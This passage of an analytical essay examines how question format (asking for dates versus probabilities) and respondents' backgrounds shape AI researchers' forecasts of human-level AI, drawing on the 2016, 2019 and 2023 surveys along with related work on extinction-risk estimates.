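The people asked for probabilities gave lower figures in eight of the nine cases and the same figure in the ninth. The effect isn't limited to AI researchers. AI Impacts had already found it on most of the questions when it tested them on workers from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs.

### Retail salespeople

In 2016, the two question formats produced different answers about retail salespeople, a milestone that most researchers consider fairly close. When asked for a year, researchers gave median answers of 5 years for a 10% chance, 13.5 years for 50% and 20 years for 90%. When asked for a probability, they gave medians of 30% within 10 years, 60% within 20 and 91.5% within 50.

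The two groups roughly agree about the next ten years. A straight line between the typed dates gives about 33% at year 10, and the typed probability was 30%. After year 10, the people who typed dates were nearly certain by year 20, while the others did not reach the same confidence until almost year 50. The 50% points are close, at 13.5 years and about 17, so comparing only those would miss most of the disagreement.

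In 2023 the two formats also gave different results at the 50% point. Adamczewski found that a 50% chance by 2043 was the median answer in the fixed-years format but later than about 85% of the answers in the fixed-probabilities format. The median fixed-years answer for 2073 was a 90% chance, and 2073 is later than the 85th-percentile date for a 90% chance in the fixed-probabilities format.

Opinion also varied widely within each format. When asked about 2043, the middle half of the fixed-years respondents gave probabilities from 30% to 90%. The format shifted a very broad distribution, and many people in the two groups gave compatible answers.

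### The 2019 survey

*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a separate survey that used both formats with a different definition of human-level AI. In autumn 2019, the researchers wrote to all 2,652 authors from the 2018 meetings of ICML and NeurIPS. They received 524 responses (20%) and used the HLMI forecasts of 289 people.

Their "human-level machine intelligence" is reached when machines can collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them in 2019. The tasks are those listed in O\*NET, and respondents could ignore any that law or culture reserves for humans. This definition is easier to meet than the ESPAI's. One group gave the probability of reaching it within 10, 20 and 50 years, and the other gave the years by which the probability would be 10%, 50% and 90%. The two groups' combined answers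 gave a 50% chance of reaching it by 2060.

To measure the effect of the format, the team ran a regression on the logarithm of each person's 50% date. It included the format along with gender, region of first degree, citations, workplace and other characteristics. The coefficient for the fixed-probabilities format was −0.570, with a standard error of 0.195. The paper's text translates this as timelines "57% shorter", but a coefficient on a logarithm has to be converted first:

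e^(−0.570) ≈ 0.57

The people who typed dates expected waits 43% shorter (95% interval 17% to 61%) than the people who typed probabilities. The second group therefore expected to wait about 1.8 times as long as the first, close to the factor of two in the ESPAI four years later.

Zhang and colleagues warn that none of their significant results would survive a Holm correction, which sets a stricter standard when a study tests many things at once. The format coefficient, with a p-value of about 0.004, narrowly fails if the correction covers all sixteen predictors in that model, because the strongest result then needs a p-value of about 0.003. But the format was an experimental condition, and both its effect and the direction of that effect could be predicted from the 2016 survey. A correction designed for searches through many variables is harsh on a replication like this, so the warning matters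 less for format than for some other predictors.

The team also contacted the 2016 respondents again and matched 49 of them to their earlier answers. It gave them the original HLMI definition and asked each person in the same format as before.

| Median answer from returning respondents | 2016 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance (27 people) | 17 | 20 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 47 | 40 |
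| Years until a 90% chance | 97 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years (22 people) | 2% | 1% |
| Chance within 20 years | 10% | 4% |
| Chance within 40 years | 22% | 10% |

In 2019 the median person in one group gave HLMI a 50% chance within 40 years, while the median person in the other group gave it 10%. The format also affected whether opinion seemed to have changed since 2016. A test on the typed probabilities found a shift towards later dates (p = 0.03), while the same test on the typed dates found no significant shift (p = 0.86). With 22 and 27 people, this is weak evidence, but it is a reason for caution about any trend measured in only one format.

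### Whether the difference could be chance

In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) objected that there was "no statistical analysis" behind the claimed difference between formats in the 2016 results. The objection is only partly fair, because Grace and colleagues included the format as a predictor in a regression in their supplement. But when they discuss the two formats, they say that the effect appeared in every prediction question and give neither its size nor a test.

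The 2019 regression gives an effect size and a standard error from a new sample. The 2023 survey is more decisive, although its paper reports no test between the formats. The average probability of HLMI within 20 years was 34.7% among people who typed probabilities. It was at least 15 percentage points higher among people who typed dates, because their curve had crossed 50% at year 17.

Chance could produce only a small part of that. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so their standard deviation can't exceed 0.5, and the standard error of the difference between the two averages is at most

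√(0.25/875 + 0.25/837) ≈ 0.024

The observed gap is more than six times this upper limit. With random assignment to the two formats, the probability of a gap that large arising by chance is far below one in a million.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues' 2018 survey at three conferences could not settle the matter because it asked for arrival dates only in the fixed-probabilities format. That choice also affects how its results compare with those of other surveys. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that within 25 years AI systems would collectively be able to do 90% of the tasks people are paid for. Zhang and colleagues used a similar threshold in 2019 and got about 41 years with both formats combined. If the formats differed by the factor of 1.8 from the regression, the people in the 2019 survey who typed dates would have given roughly 31 years. The format could then explain about ten of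 the sixteen years between the two surveys' results.

Earlier surveys of HLMI dates, such as Müller and Bostrom's, also asked for years at given probabilities, so the right comparison is the 40-year median from the same format in 2016, not the 45-year combined forecast.

### Ranges that are too narrow

Psychologists compared the two formats long before anyone used them to ask about AI. In a 1974 article on judgement under uncertainty, Tversky and Kahneman described an experiment with 24 quantities, such as the distance by air from New Delhi to Peking. One group named values that they thought the true figure had a 10% or 90% chance of exceeding. A second group saw the first group's median values and judged the odds that the true figure exceeded each one. If the two groups had been consistent, the second would have given odds of nine to one, but its median odds were three to one.

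Events that the first group gave a 10% chance happened 24% of the time, so its ranges were too narrow. The second group was too cautious, giving an average probability of 34% to events that happened 26% of the time.

In 2004, Anders Winman, Patrik Hansson and Peter Juslin found that people were badly overconfident when they produced a range for an unknown quantity, but that the overconfidence almost vanished when people judged the probability that a given range contained the answer. The researchers suggested that people call to mind a small sample of similar cases and treat it as if it were the whole population. The proportion of a small sample that falls inside a given range is a fair estimate of the true proportion, but the sample's spread is usually too narrow because a few cases rarely include the extremes.

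Suppose someone thinks of four ways that AI could develop, with four arrival dates, and reports the earliest and latest as an 80% range. If the four dates are random draws from a wider set of possibilities, a fifth draw will fall within that range only 60% of the time.

The fixed-probabilities format asks people to produce a range, while the fixed-years format asks them to judge given dates, so this theory predicts a steeper curve from the fixed-probabilities format. This holds for the three 2016 comparisons where the fixed-probabilities answers implied a 90% chance by a given date. The fixed-years group gave 75%, 60% and 50% for the same dates. The 75%, for truck drivers, equals the three-to-one odds that Tversky and Kahneman reported.

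But squeezing a range towards its middle doesn't move the middle, so it can't explain why the even-chance date for HLMI was 17 years away in one format and 34 in the other. It also predicts the wrong direction at the low end. Where the typed dates implied a 10% chance, people judging the given dates should have said about 25%, but they said 5%, 3.5% and 3%.

### The offered years

The dates in a fixed-years question may influence the answer. Someone who reads "within 20 years" may start from the idea that the event will happen in about 20 years and adjust from there. This anchoring pulls the probability for each offered date towards 50%. It would make people's probabilities too low for milestones they expect soon and too high for distant ones.

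In 2005 Craig Fox and Robert Clemen described a related effect they called partition dependence. When analysts divide possible outcomes into categories, people start from equal probabilities for each and adjust too little. Fox and Clemen found the bias even among leading experts in decision analysis, though it was smaller among people who knew more about the subject.

Three offered dates divide the future into four periods. With dates of 10, 20 and 50 years, a person who spread probability evenly across the periods would answer 25%, 50% and 75%. For retail salespeople, a pull towards these answers would lower the 20-year probability from 90%, which matches the direction observed. For FAOL, it would shift answers in the opposite direction to the one observed. The dates respondents gave in 2023 imply roughly a 20% chance within 50 years, and an even spread would raise that towards 75%, but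 the median probability respondents gave was 10%.

However, the offered years do seem to influence answers. When Zhang and colleagues repeated 18 of the 2016 questions about narrow AI tasks, they changed the dates from 10, 20 and 50 years to 1, 5 and 10. This made year 10 the latest date instead of the earliest, so a respondent who spread probability evenly across the four intervals would give it 75% instead of 25%. The median probability for year 10 rose for all 18 tasks, from about 39% to about 69% on average.

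Part of the rise must reflect progress in AI between the surveys. The fixed-probabilities answers serve as a check, because that format offered the same 10%, 50% and 90% in both surveys. There the even-chance date moved earlier for eleven tasks and later for six, and stayed put for one. These are four of the six that moved later:

| Task | Years to a 50% chance, 2016 | Same, 2019 | Chance within 10 years, 2016 | Same, 2019 |
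|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group unseen objects | 4.5 | 5 | 50% | 98% |
| Fold laundry | 5.5 | 10 | 55% | 80% |
| Recognise an object seen once | 8 | 10 | 25% | 60% |
| Write a history essay | 7 | 10 | 25% | 85% |

On these tasks, the dates respondents typed moved later, while the probabilities they typed rose sharply. The 2019 questions were also harder in one respect, because they asked when somebody would achieve the task and make it public, not just when it would be feasible. The essay task had changed from a high-school assignment to a ten-page paper for a college class. Each median comes from only 10 to 29 people, so single rows are weak evidence, but the rise across all 18 tasks is hard to dismiss.

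With the new dates, the usual format effect could reverse. In 2019, respondents asked for dates gave five tasks a 50% chance at exactly 10 years. Those asked for probabilities gave the same tasks a 60% to 85% chance within 10 years, which is an earlier forecast. The choice of dates can therefore change the size of the format effect and sometimes its direction.

### Round numbers

People who type probabilities favour certain figures. Adamczewski reports that many ESPAI respondents gave exactly 0% or 100%. More than a quarter gave 100% for retail salespeople by 2073, and the median answer for FAOL within 10 years was 0%. An answer of 50% can also mean "I have no idea", as Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin argued in 1999.

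Bunching of this kind shifts forecasts in both directions. Answers of 0% make distant milestones look later, and answers of 100% make near ones look earlier. Noncommittal answers of 50% make distant milestones look earlier and near ones look later.

Answers of zero are too rare to explain the HLMI result. In 2023 the 15th-percentile answer for 20 years was 4%, so fewer than 15% of people answered zero. If they had all meant 5%, the average would rise by less than one percentage point, but the gap between the formats at that date is more than 15 points. Zeros are common for FAOL and probably matter more there.

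### Stopping at the first plausible answer

The observed direction is simple to state. People who type probabilities give lower figures than the typed dates imply, at the top, middle and bottom of the curve. None of the mechanisms so far predicts this throughout:

| Mechanism | Where typed dates imply 90% | Where they imply 50% | Where they imply 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranges too narrow | Lower | Same | Higher |
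| Offered years as anchors | Lower | Same | Higher |
| Probability spread over the intervals | Lower | Lower at the first date, higher at the last | Higher |
| Bunching at round numbers | Either | Either | Either |
| Observed in 2016 | 75%, 60%, 50% | 50%, 30%, 10% | 5%, 3.5%, 3% |

Another kind of anchoring predicts that people will give earlier forecasts when asked for a year than when asked for a probability. Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich reported in 2006 that people who adjust from a starting value tend to stop at the first plausible answer they reach. Someone asked for a year naturally starts from today and moves forward until the date seems reasonable, which gives an early date. Someone asked for a probability naturally starts from 0% and moves up until the figure seems reasonable, which gives a low probability and so a late forecast.

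This would also explain why the gap widens for distant milestones. Researchers who think the 50% date for truck drivers could be anywhere from 8 to 12 years away will give similar answers whichever end of that range they start from. If their plausible dates for HLMI run from 15 to 60 years away, their answers will depend heavily on where they start. Most respondents have wide ranges for HLMI because few had thought much about it before the survey.

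No experiment on AI forecasts seems to have tested this idea, so it remains a conjecture that fits the pattern. Laboratory results give it some indirect support. In 2008 Ali Abbas, David Budescu and two colleagues compared the formats by having people choose between bets on an unknown quantity and bets on a probability wheel. Fixing the value of the quantity worked slightly better than fixing the probability. Participants reached each answer through a series of comparisons, which leaves less room for a starting point to have an effect than typing a number into an empty box does.

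A direct test would need only one more version of the question, asking for the chance that HLMI will *not* exist within 20 years. A consistent respondent who gives HLMI a 30% chance of existing by then should answer 70%. If people adjust upward from zero but stop too early, they will answer less than 70%, and the fixed-years format will produce earlier forecasts than it does now. If the formats differ because people's ranges are narrow, reversing the question should not change the forecasts.

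## When wording can create, hide or leave untouched a group difference

If the answer format alone can double the predicted wait for HLMI, a reported difference between two groups of researchers might exist only because the groups answered different questions. This is sometimes true, and we can identify those cases with simple algebra.

In a matched comparison, both groups answer the same question, in the same format, at the same time. The milestone's definition and the preceding questions must also be the same, since the questions about specific jobs may be part of why FAOL forecasts are so late. A survey that uses several formats still gives a matched comparison if it assigns them at random with the same odds in both groups. The 2023 ESPAI did this, so its results for researchers educated in Asia and in North America are matched. Comparing the ESPAI with a dates-only survey of another group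 would not be a matched comparison.

Matching applies only to the question, so the groups can still differ in age, field or willingness to take surveys.

### Group, wording and interaction

When two groups, A and B, each answer two wordings of a question, four quantities describe every possible result. The overall level, μ, is A's answer to wording 1. The group effect, G, is how much later B's answer to wording 1 is than A's. The wording effect, W, is how much A's answer changes under wording 2. The interaction, I, is how much more B's answer changes than A's.

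| | Wording 1 | Wording 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | μ | μ + W |
| Group B | μ + G | μ + G + W + I |

Any four numbers fit this table, so the decomposition assumes nothing about the respondents. The two matched comparisons are the differences within each column:

Wording 1: (μ + G) − μ = G

Wording 2: (μ + G + W + I) − (μ + W) = G + I

The wording effect W cancels in both gaps, so its size affects neither. If the interaction is zero, the two gaps are equal.

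The wording effect W doesn't cancel when the two groups answer different wordings. If group B answers wording 2 and group A answers wording 1, the apparent gap is G + W + I. If they swap wordings, it is G − W.

For a random mix of wordings, let p_A and p_B be the shares of each group that received wording 2. The gap between the two groups' averages is then

G + p_B × I + (p_B − p_A) × W

The last term disappears when the shares are equal. Random assignment makes them nearly equal, so the term is small in a large survey. The 2023 HLMI results by region include 624 people educated in Asia and 414 educated in North America. By chance, the two groups' shares would typically differ by about three percentage points, which would change the gap between the groups by roughly half a year when the formats give answers 17 years apart.

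The formula for mixes is exact for probabilities at a given date, because the aggregate forecast is an average of probabilities, but it is only approximate for waiting times. For example, the two formats gave waiting times of 17 and 34 years in 2023, and pooling them gave 24 years rather than the midpoint of 25.5.

### Two invented comparisons

Suppose one team asks academics about HLMI in terms of dates, while another asks company researchers in terms of probabilities. Both groups hold exactly the views of the 2023 ESPAI respondents. The academics' forecast reaches 50% after 17 years and the company researchers' after 34. A journalist could then report that industry expects HLMI 17 years later than academia does, although the two groups agree. G and I are zero, and W is the entire gap.

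Now suppose the company researchers really are more sceptical and always expect a wait 1.5 times as long.

| | Asked for dates | Asked for probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Academics | 17 years | 34 years |
| Company researchers | 25.5 years | 51 years |
| Gap in years | 8.5 | 17 |
| Ratio | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Both columns are matched comparisons, and both correctly show that the company researchers expect HLMI later. But the gap in years is twice as large in one column as in the other.

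In this example, asking the two groups differently worded questions can reverse or hide the difference between them, which is worse than getting its size wrong. If the company researchers give dates (25.5 years) and the academics give probabilities (34 years), the company researchers look 8.5 years more optimistic, although they are the more sceptical group. If their waits were twice as long as the academics' instead of 1.5 times, both surveys would report 34 years and the disagreement would not show.

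### Years or ratios

Whether the company researchers example contains an interaction depends on the unit. Measured in years, it does. The company researchers' answer of 51 years breaks down as

17 + 8.5 + 17 + 8.5 = 51

where the last 8.5 is the interaction. Measured in ratios, the same answer is

17 × 1.5 × 2 × 1 = 51

and the final 1 means no interaction at all. The choice works the other way too. A group that always expects HLMI 8.5 years later would answer 25.5 and 42.5 years. It has no interaction in years, but its ratio to the academics falls from 1.5 to 1.25.

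A claim that the group gap depends on the wording means little unless we know whether the gap is measured in years or as a ratio. In the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues found that respondents educated in North America expected HLMI, which was defined by tasks, 44 years later than those educated in Asia, and FAOL, which was defined by occupations, 64 years later. The regional gap is larger for occupations in years but smaller as a ratio, at 1.6 for occupations against 2.5 for tasks. The sample for occupations was small.

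Comparing waits as ratios has some advantages. A wait can't be negative, and typical answers run from a few years to several centuries, so ten extra years means much more to someone who expects HLMI in 10 years than to someone who expects it in 200. Grace and colleagues analysed the 2016 answers this way, with a regression on the logarithm of each person's 50% date. The model had terms for region and format but no interaction between them, so it assumes that asking for dates shortens the wait by the same fraction in every region. It estimates that fraction at 29% (p = 0.04).

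The ratio between the waits given by the two formats may not be constant. In the 2016 medians, the wait from the fixed-years format was about 1.0 times the wait from the fixed-probabilities format for truck drivers, 1.3 times for retail salespeople and 1.6 times for HLMI, so the ratio was larger for milestones expected later. If the ratio also grows when a group expects the same milestone later, a more sceptical group should show a larger format effect than an optimistic one, whether the effect is measured in years or as a ratio. The evidence for this is indirect because the figures compare milestones, not groups.

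Years are still the better unit for some purposes. A government that needs fifteen years to reform its pension system cares whether two expert groups' forecasts differ by 8.5 or 17 years, and the constant ratio is little help.

Asking for probabilities at a fixed date can also hide a group difference, because probabilities can't go below zero. In Adamczewski's 2023 tables, the median probability of FAOL within 10 years was 0%. A group expecting FAOL in 100 years and a group expecting it in 300 could both give that answer, and then even a perfectly matched comparison would show no gap.

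### The argument that group differences are artefacts

A tempting argument runs as follows. Wording moves answers more than group membership does, so the differences between groups are artefacts of wording.

The next section compares the sizes in the opening claim. Even if that claim is true, the conclusion follows only if the groups answered different wordings or reacted differently to the same one. Thick boots may add more to a person's measured height than the average difference between the people of two towns, but if everyone wears the boots, the measured difference between the towns stays the same. The boots would distort the comparison if only one town wore them.

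In the notation above, a matched gap is G or G + I. W appears in neither, so a large W is not a reason to doubt G, contrary to the argument. If W were a hundred years and G were five, a matched comparison with no interaction would still give a gap of five years.

The argument does hold for comparisons across surveys. The format could explain most of the gap between Gruetzemacher and colleagues' results and Zhang and colleagues', so that gap is not good evidence that two communities disagree. If wording can double the forecast wait, the results of two differently worded surveys need to differ by much more than a factor of two to suggest that their respondents hold different views.

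Wording can also make a group difference disappear if the interaction between wording and group is about as large as the group effect and has the opposite sign. In the invented example, the gap would disappear in the fixed-years format if the academics' wait doubled from 17 to 34 years while the company researchers' wait rose by only a third, from 25.5 to 34. A critic dismissing a matched gap needs to give some reason to expect wording to affect the two groups that differently.

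The size of the wording effect matters a little here, because a bigger effect leaves room for a bigger interaction. If one group reacts to wording 20% more strongly than another, the interaction is 3.4 years for the 17-year gap between formats and about 14 years for the 69-year gap between the all-tasks and all-occupations forecasts. A large wording effect is therefore a fair reason to check whether a group gap holds under both wordings, but it doesn't show that the gap will fail the check.

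### Extinction risk in two answer formats

The largest wording effect on record for estimates about AI is the drop of nearly six orders of magnitude in college graduates' estimates of extinction risk. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament on existential risks. According to Bridget Williams, who wrote up some of the results with the institute, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts took part. The institute also asked the graduates, mostly from the UK and the US, some of the tournament's questions.

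Karger and colleagues reported in 2023 that the 912 graduates, when first asked for percentages, gave median estimates of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up survey, people from the same sample saw ten reference probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2) and a random newborn becoming a US president (1 in 10 million), and then filled in the X in "1 in X". The median for extinction from any cause fell to 1 in 15 million, and the median for extinction caused by AI fell by a factor of 600,000, to 1 in 30 million.

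The follow-up changed both the list of reference events and the form of the answer. Readers who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* disagreed about which change mattered more. One thought the answer form did, because people usually see odds when reading about lotteries and percentages when reading about elections. Another suspected the list of rare events. A third suggested a replication to separate the two, with one version giving the rare events as percentages and another using "1 in X" for everyday events such as the roll of a die.

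The experts and superforecasters never answered in the "1 in X" form, so the experiment measured the wording effect in only one of the two groups needed to show an interaction. It is evidence for an interaction only if experts would have reacted differently. An employee of the institute, commenting on the announcement in a personal capacity, thought they would have, because most of the experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are more used to working with probabilities. Grace and colleagues similarly guess that their own respondents' quantitative training might make them less sensitive to a list of rare events.

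Both guesses are plausible, and both imply an interaction. For there to be no interaction on a ratio scale, the AI experts' median would have to fall by the same factor of 600,000, from 3% to 1 in 20 million. The table below shows how much the interaction depends on how the untested groups would have answered. Only the top row and the graduates' column are real data.

| Estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters | College graduates |
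|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in percentages | 3% | 0.38% | 2% |
| "1 in X", if all groups shift equally | 1 in 20 million | 1 in 160 million | 1 in 30 million |
| "1 in X", if experts fall 10,000-fold and superforecasters 1,000-fold | 1 in 330,000 | 1 in 260,000 | 1 in 30 million |
| "1 in X", if only graduates shift | 3% | 0.38% | 1 in 30 million |

In percentages, the experts' estimate is about eight times the superforecasters'. In the third row, which uses numbers that one of the commenters offered as a possibility, the superforecasters are slightly more worried than the experts. The experts and the public are close together in percentages but differ by a factor of 900,000 in the last row.

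Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion, with incentives to share good arguments, hardly moved the specialists and superforecasters towards each other. The tournament did not test whether their disagreement would be the same size in another answer format.

AI researchers have been asked about extinction in different wordings, though always with answers in percentages. In 2023 Grace and colleagues gave random subsets of respondents one of three versions, which asked about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment from AI advances, the same outcome caused specifically by a failure to control AI, or the outcome within the next 100 years. The medians were all 5% or 10%. Slightly more people gave at least a 10% chance to the version about losing control than to the general version (51% against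 47%), even though it describes a narrower event. These differences are far smaller than a factor of 600,000, but the three versions are also much more alike than "2%" and "1 in 30 million".

The same survey offers weak evidence on whether thinking about AI risk protects people from this effect. If people give high estimates because they aren't used to thinking about small probabilities, those who have thought most about AI risk should give lower ones. Their median was higher, at 9%, against 5% among people who had thought little about it. But worried people are also more likely to spend time thinking about the risk, which could explain the difference.

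### Two groups and two formats in one survey

A proper test needs both groups to answer in both formats. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) ran such a survey in May 2024 for *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, with 582 AI researchers and a nationally representative sample of 825 US adults. They asked when an AI system will exist that has subjective experience, meaning that it can perceive and feel from its own point of view. Each respondent gave either probabilities for three dates or dates for three probabilities.

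| Median answer | AI researchers | US public |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that such a system existed in 2024 | 1% | 5% |
| Chance by 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| Chance by 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Year with a 10% chance | 2030 | 2030 |
| Year with a 50% chance | 2050 | 2050 |
| Year with a 90% chance | 2100 | 2075 |

The team fitted a curve to each person's answers and compared the median dates. They found no significant difference between the researchers and the public (p = 0.38) or between the formats (p = 0.88). But each test covered only one factor, so neither could detect an interaction, and both compared the middle of the curve, where the groups agree.

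For 2100, the direction of the group difference depends on the wording. Among people who gave probabilities, researchers thought the event more likely by then than the public did, at 70% against 60%. Among people who gave dates, the median member of the public gave the event a 90% chance by 2075, while the median researcher did so only by 2100. The gap between the two wordings at 2100 is 20 percentage points for researchers and at least 30 for the public.

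Answers to a separate question suggest why. When asked how likely it was that AI would never have subjective experience, researchers gave a median answer of 10% and the public 25%. Someone who gives "never" a 25% chance can't consistently name a year by which AI has a 90% chance of having subjective experience, because that chance can't exceed 75%. At least half the public sample gave "never" a chance of 25% or more. But respondents couldn't answer "never" when asked for a date, which Dreksler and colleagues warn may have made those forecasts too early. This restriction affects the public more because they are more sceptical, so asking for dates hides a real difference between the groups.

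When respondents type in a year, the median tends to jump between round numbers such as 2075 and 2100, so the exact sizes of the group differences are not very reliable. The mechanism is still sound, and it would apply to any milestone that one group is more likely to think impossible.

Interactions are also harder to detect than group or wording effects. In a survey with four equal cells, the standard error of an interaction is twice that of either effect, so detecting one of the same size takes four times as many people. Grace and colleagues drew HLMI curves for 2023 by region and by format, but not by both together. If the 624 respondents educated in Asia and the 414 educated in North America were divided evenly between the formats, the interaction would have a standard error of up to six percentage points at any given date. An interaction of twelve points or more would probably be detectable.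 The gap between the formats at 20 years was only a little over fifteen points, so a survey of that size could reliably detect an interaction only if one group reacted to the format very differently from the other.

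## Group gaps and wording gaps inside the same survey

Of the personal characteristics that survey teams have recorded, the region of a researcher's first degree is associated with the largest difference in HLMI dates. For the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues report an aggregate forecast of 30 years from the 68 respondents who had studied in Asia and 74 years from the 64 who had studied in North America. That 44-year gap comes from a matched comparison and is about twice the gap between the two answer formats in the same year.

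### Region of first degree

The gap also appears between the two countries with the most respondents in 2016, so it doesn't come from grouping unlike countries together. The forecast was 28 years for the 36 respondents who had studied in China and 76 years for the 53 who had studied in the United States.

Where someone earned their first degree is only a stand-in for where they come from, and many of the respondents who studied in Asia now work elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues, who used the same stand-in in 2019, cite an estimate that it can misclassify up to 20% of people. These errors should make the measured gap smaller than the true one.

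People who studied in Asia might also differ in career stage or in other ways that affect forecasts. The regression on the logarithm of the 2016 dates checks for this by including gender, citations and seniority along with region and answer format. The coefficient for North America relative to Asia was 1.05, with a standard error of 0.21. Since e^1.05 ≈ 2.9, people who had studied in North America expected to wait 2.9 times as long as otherwise similar people who had studied in Asia (95% interval 1.9 to 4.3). The ratio for Europe was 1.7. In the same model, typing probabilities instead of dates lengthened the expected wait by a factor of only 1.4 (1.0 to 2.0).

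In 2016, 2022 and 2023, Grace and colleagues found that respondents who had studied in Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those who had studied in North America. They don't give the size of the 2022 gap. For 2023, they report that people who had studied in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else combined.

The 44-year gap in 2016 and the 11-year gap in 2023 aren't directly comparable, because the first sets Asia against North America, the most sceptical large region, and the second sets Asia against the rest of the world. A rough calculation gives the 2016 gap between Asia and the rest of the world. That year, 32% of the HLMI respondents with a known region had studied in Asia. If they expected HLMI in 30 years and the whole sample expected it in 45, everyone else expected it in about 52 years, which is 22 years later, or 1.7 times as long. In 2023 the share was 39%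 and the whole sample's forecast was 24 years, so an 11-year gap implies forecasts of about 18 and 29 years, a ratio of 1.6. The regional gap in years halved because the forecasts roughly halved, while the ratio hardly changed.

The gap has little effect on the headline HLMI date. The rise in the Asian share of respondents from 32% to 39% would make the 2023 forecast less than a year earlier. People in Asia also had a lower response rate. If they had responded as often as others, their share would have been about 46%, and the forecast would also have been less than a year earlier.

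The 2019 survey provides a check with an easier definition of human-level AI. In the fullest regression by Zhang and colleagues, the coefficient for Asia relative to North America was −0.495, with a standard error of 0.230. People who had studied in North America therefore expected a wait 1.6 times as long as those who had studied in Asia (95% interval 1.05 to 2.6). Zhang and colleagues report 49% shorter waits for people who studied in Asia instead of 39%, the same error as with the format coefficient. They also write that only the answer format significantly predicted forecasts in this model, although their table marks the Asia coefficient as significant at the 5% level.

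Taken alone, the regional result would be weak. In a second model, which covered only work and background, the only significant predictor was not having an answer on familiarity with AI safety. People without an answer expected waits about 41% shorter, and the statistical evidence for that effect is about as strong as for the regional one. A missing answer is a poor basis for a theory, and this is the kind of chance finding that the authors warned multiple comparisons can produce. The regional gap is more likely to be real because the 2016 survey had already found a gap in the same direction, and the 2022 and 2023 surveys found it again.

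The 2019 ratio of 1.6 is well below the 2.9 from the 2016 regression. The ratios differ by 0.55 on the log scale, with a standard error of 0.31, so chance could explain the difference. The two surveys also defined human-level AI differently.

### Seniority, citations, gender, employer and venue

No other characteristic has gone with a clear difference in HLMI dates, though several of these null results come from small samples.

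In 2016, neither seniority (years since starting a PhD) nor citations predicted the forecast. In the regression, one standard deviation more seniority was associated with a 10% longer wait, with a 95% interval from 15% shorter to 42% longer. For citations, the estimate was 10% shorter, with an interval from 30% shorter to 17% longer. These intervals rule out effects close to the size of the regional gap, but seniority could still have mattered as much as the answer format did that year.

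The 2023 evidence on seniority and citations is thinner than the survey's size suggests. Grace and colleagues split respondents into quarters by time in the field and by citations, and found no significant effect of either. But of the 1,714 people who answered the HLMI question, the citation chart covers only 229 and the seniority chart 208. These counts are consistent with the charts using only the random sample of 369 respondents whose public records the team had looked up, about 62% of whom would have been asked the HLMI question. With 50 to 60 people in each quarter, the difference between the top and bottom quarters in the average probability of HLMI within 20 years has a standard error of about six or seven percentage points. The two answer formats differed by just over fifteen points at that date, and the survey could easily have missed a seniority gap two-thirds as large.

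The samples include too few women to measure a gender gap well. Women made up 5% of respondents in 2016, according to Grace and colleagues' preprint. They expected shorter waits than men in both regressions, by 22% in 2016 and 31% in 2019 (where the category also includes people who gave another gender). The intervals are very wide, from 64% shorter to 68% longer in 2016 and from 61% shorter to 22% longer in 2019. For 2023, the team reports that women expected less extreme outcomes from HLMI, whether good or bad, but mentions no difference in timing.

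Only the 2019 survey has a published estimate of the timing gap between academia and industry. Academics expected to wait 19% longer than people in industry, with an interval from 16% shorter to 69% longer. The 2016 regression did not include type of employer. In 2023 the team compared HLMI dates with several characteristics it had looked up, including whether people worked in industry or academia, but reported only that most showed no significant association.

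The best-measured null result is for publication venue. In 2023, the dates from NeurIPS or ICML authors and from other respondents were less than seven months apart for 35 of the 38 milestones compared, including HLMI. The exceptions were telephone banking (1.3 years), beating professional testers at all Atari games (4.5 years) and FAOL (6.3 years).

The venue terms in the 2019 regression are almost impossible to interpret individually. Everyone in the sample had published at NeurIPS or ICML, which left no baseline group, and only 10 of the 296 people had published at both. As a result, both coefficients have very large standard errors. The difference between them implies that NeurIPS authors expected a wait about 1.4 times as long as ICML authors did, but the paper gives no margin of error for that comparison.

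### The gaps side by side

In the tables below, each ratio is the longer wait divided by the shorter one. The 2016 waits for the two answer formats come from the median answers on the AI Impacts page for that survey, with a curve fitted to the typed probabilities. The other 2016 waits come from aggregate forecasts.

| 2016 | Waits in years | Gap in years | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks and all occupations | 45 and 120 | 75 | 2.7 |
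| Studied in China and in the United States, all tasks | 28 and 76 | 48 | 2.7 |
| Studied in Asia and in North America, all tasks | 30 and 74 | 44 | 2.5 |
| Typed dates and typed probabilities, all tasks | 40 and 62 | 22 | 1.6 |

In 2016, the gap between Asia and North America was twice as large in years as the gap between the question formats. As a ratio, it was nearly as large as the effect of asking about occupations instead of tasks, and the gap between people who had studied in China and those who had studied in the United States was as large as that effect. Based on the 2016 results alone, one could reasonably have concluded that a researcher's background mattered about as much as the wording of the question.

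The 2019 survey did not ask about occupations, so the answer format is the only wording difference to compare. The survey's regression gives ratios directly. The years in the next table are approximate, calculated by spreading each ratio evenly around the combined forecast of 41 years.

| 2019 | Ratio | 95% interval | Approximate gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed probabilities and typed dates | 1.8 | 1.2 to 2.6 | 24 |
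| Studied in North America and in Asia | 1.6 | 1.05 to 2.6 | 21 |
| Men and everyone else | 1.5 | 0.8 to 2.6 | 15 |
| Academia and industry | 1.2 | 0.8 to 1.7 | 7 |

The region gap and the format effect are nearly the same size here. The format effect is slightly larger and better established, but the two intervals overlap almost completely. The gender gap would be almost as large if it were real, but the data are insufficient to tell whether it is.

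For 2022, the only gap with a published size is between all tasks and all occupations. The forecast wait was 104 years longer for occupations, or almost four times as long.

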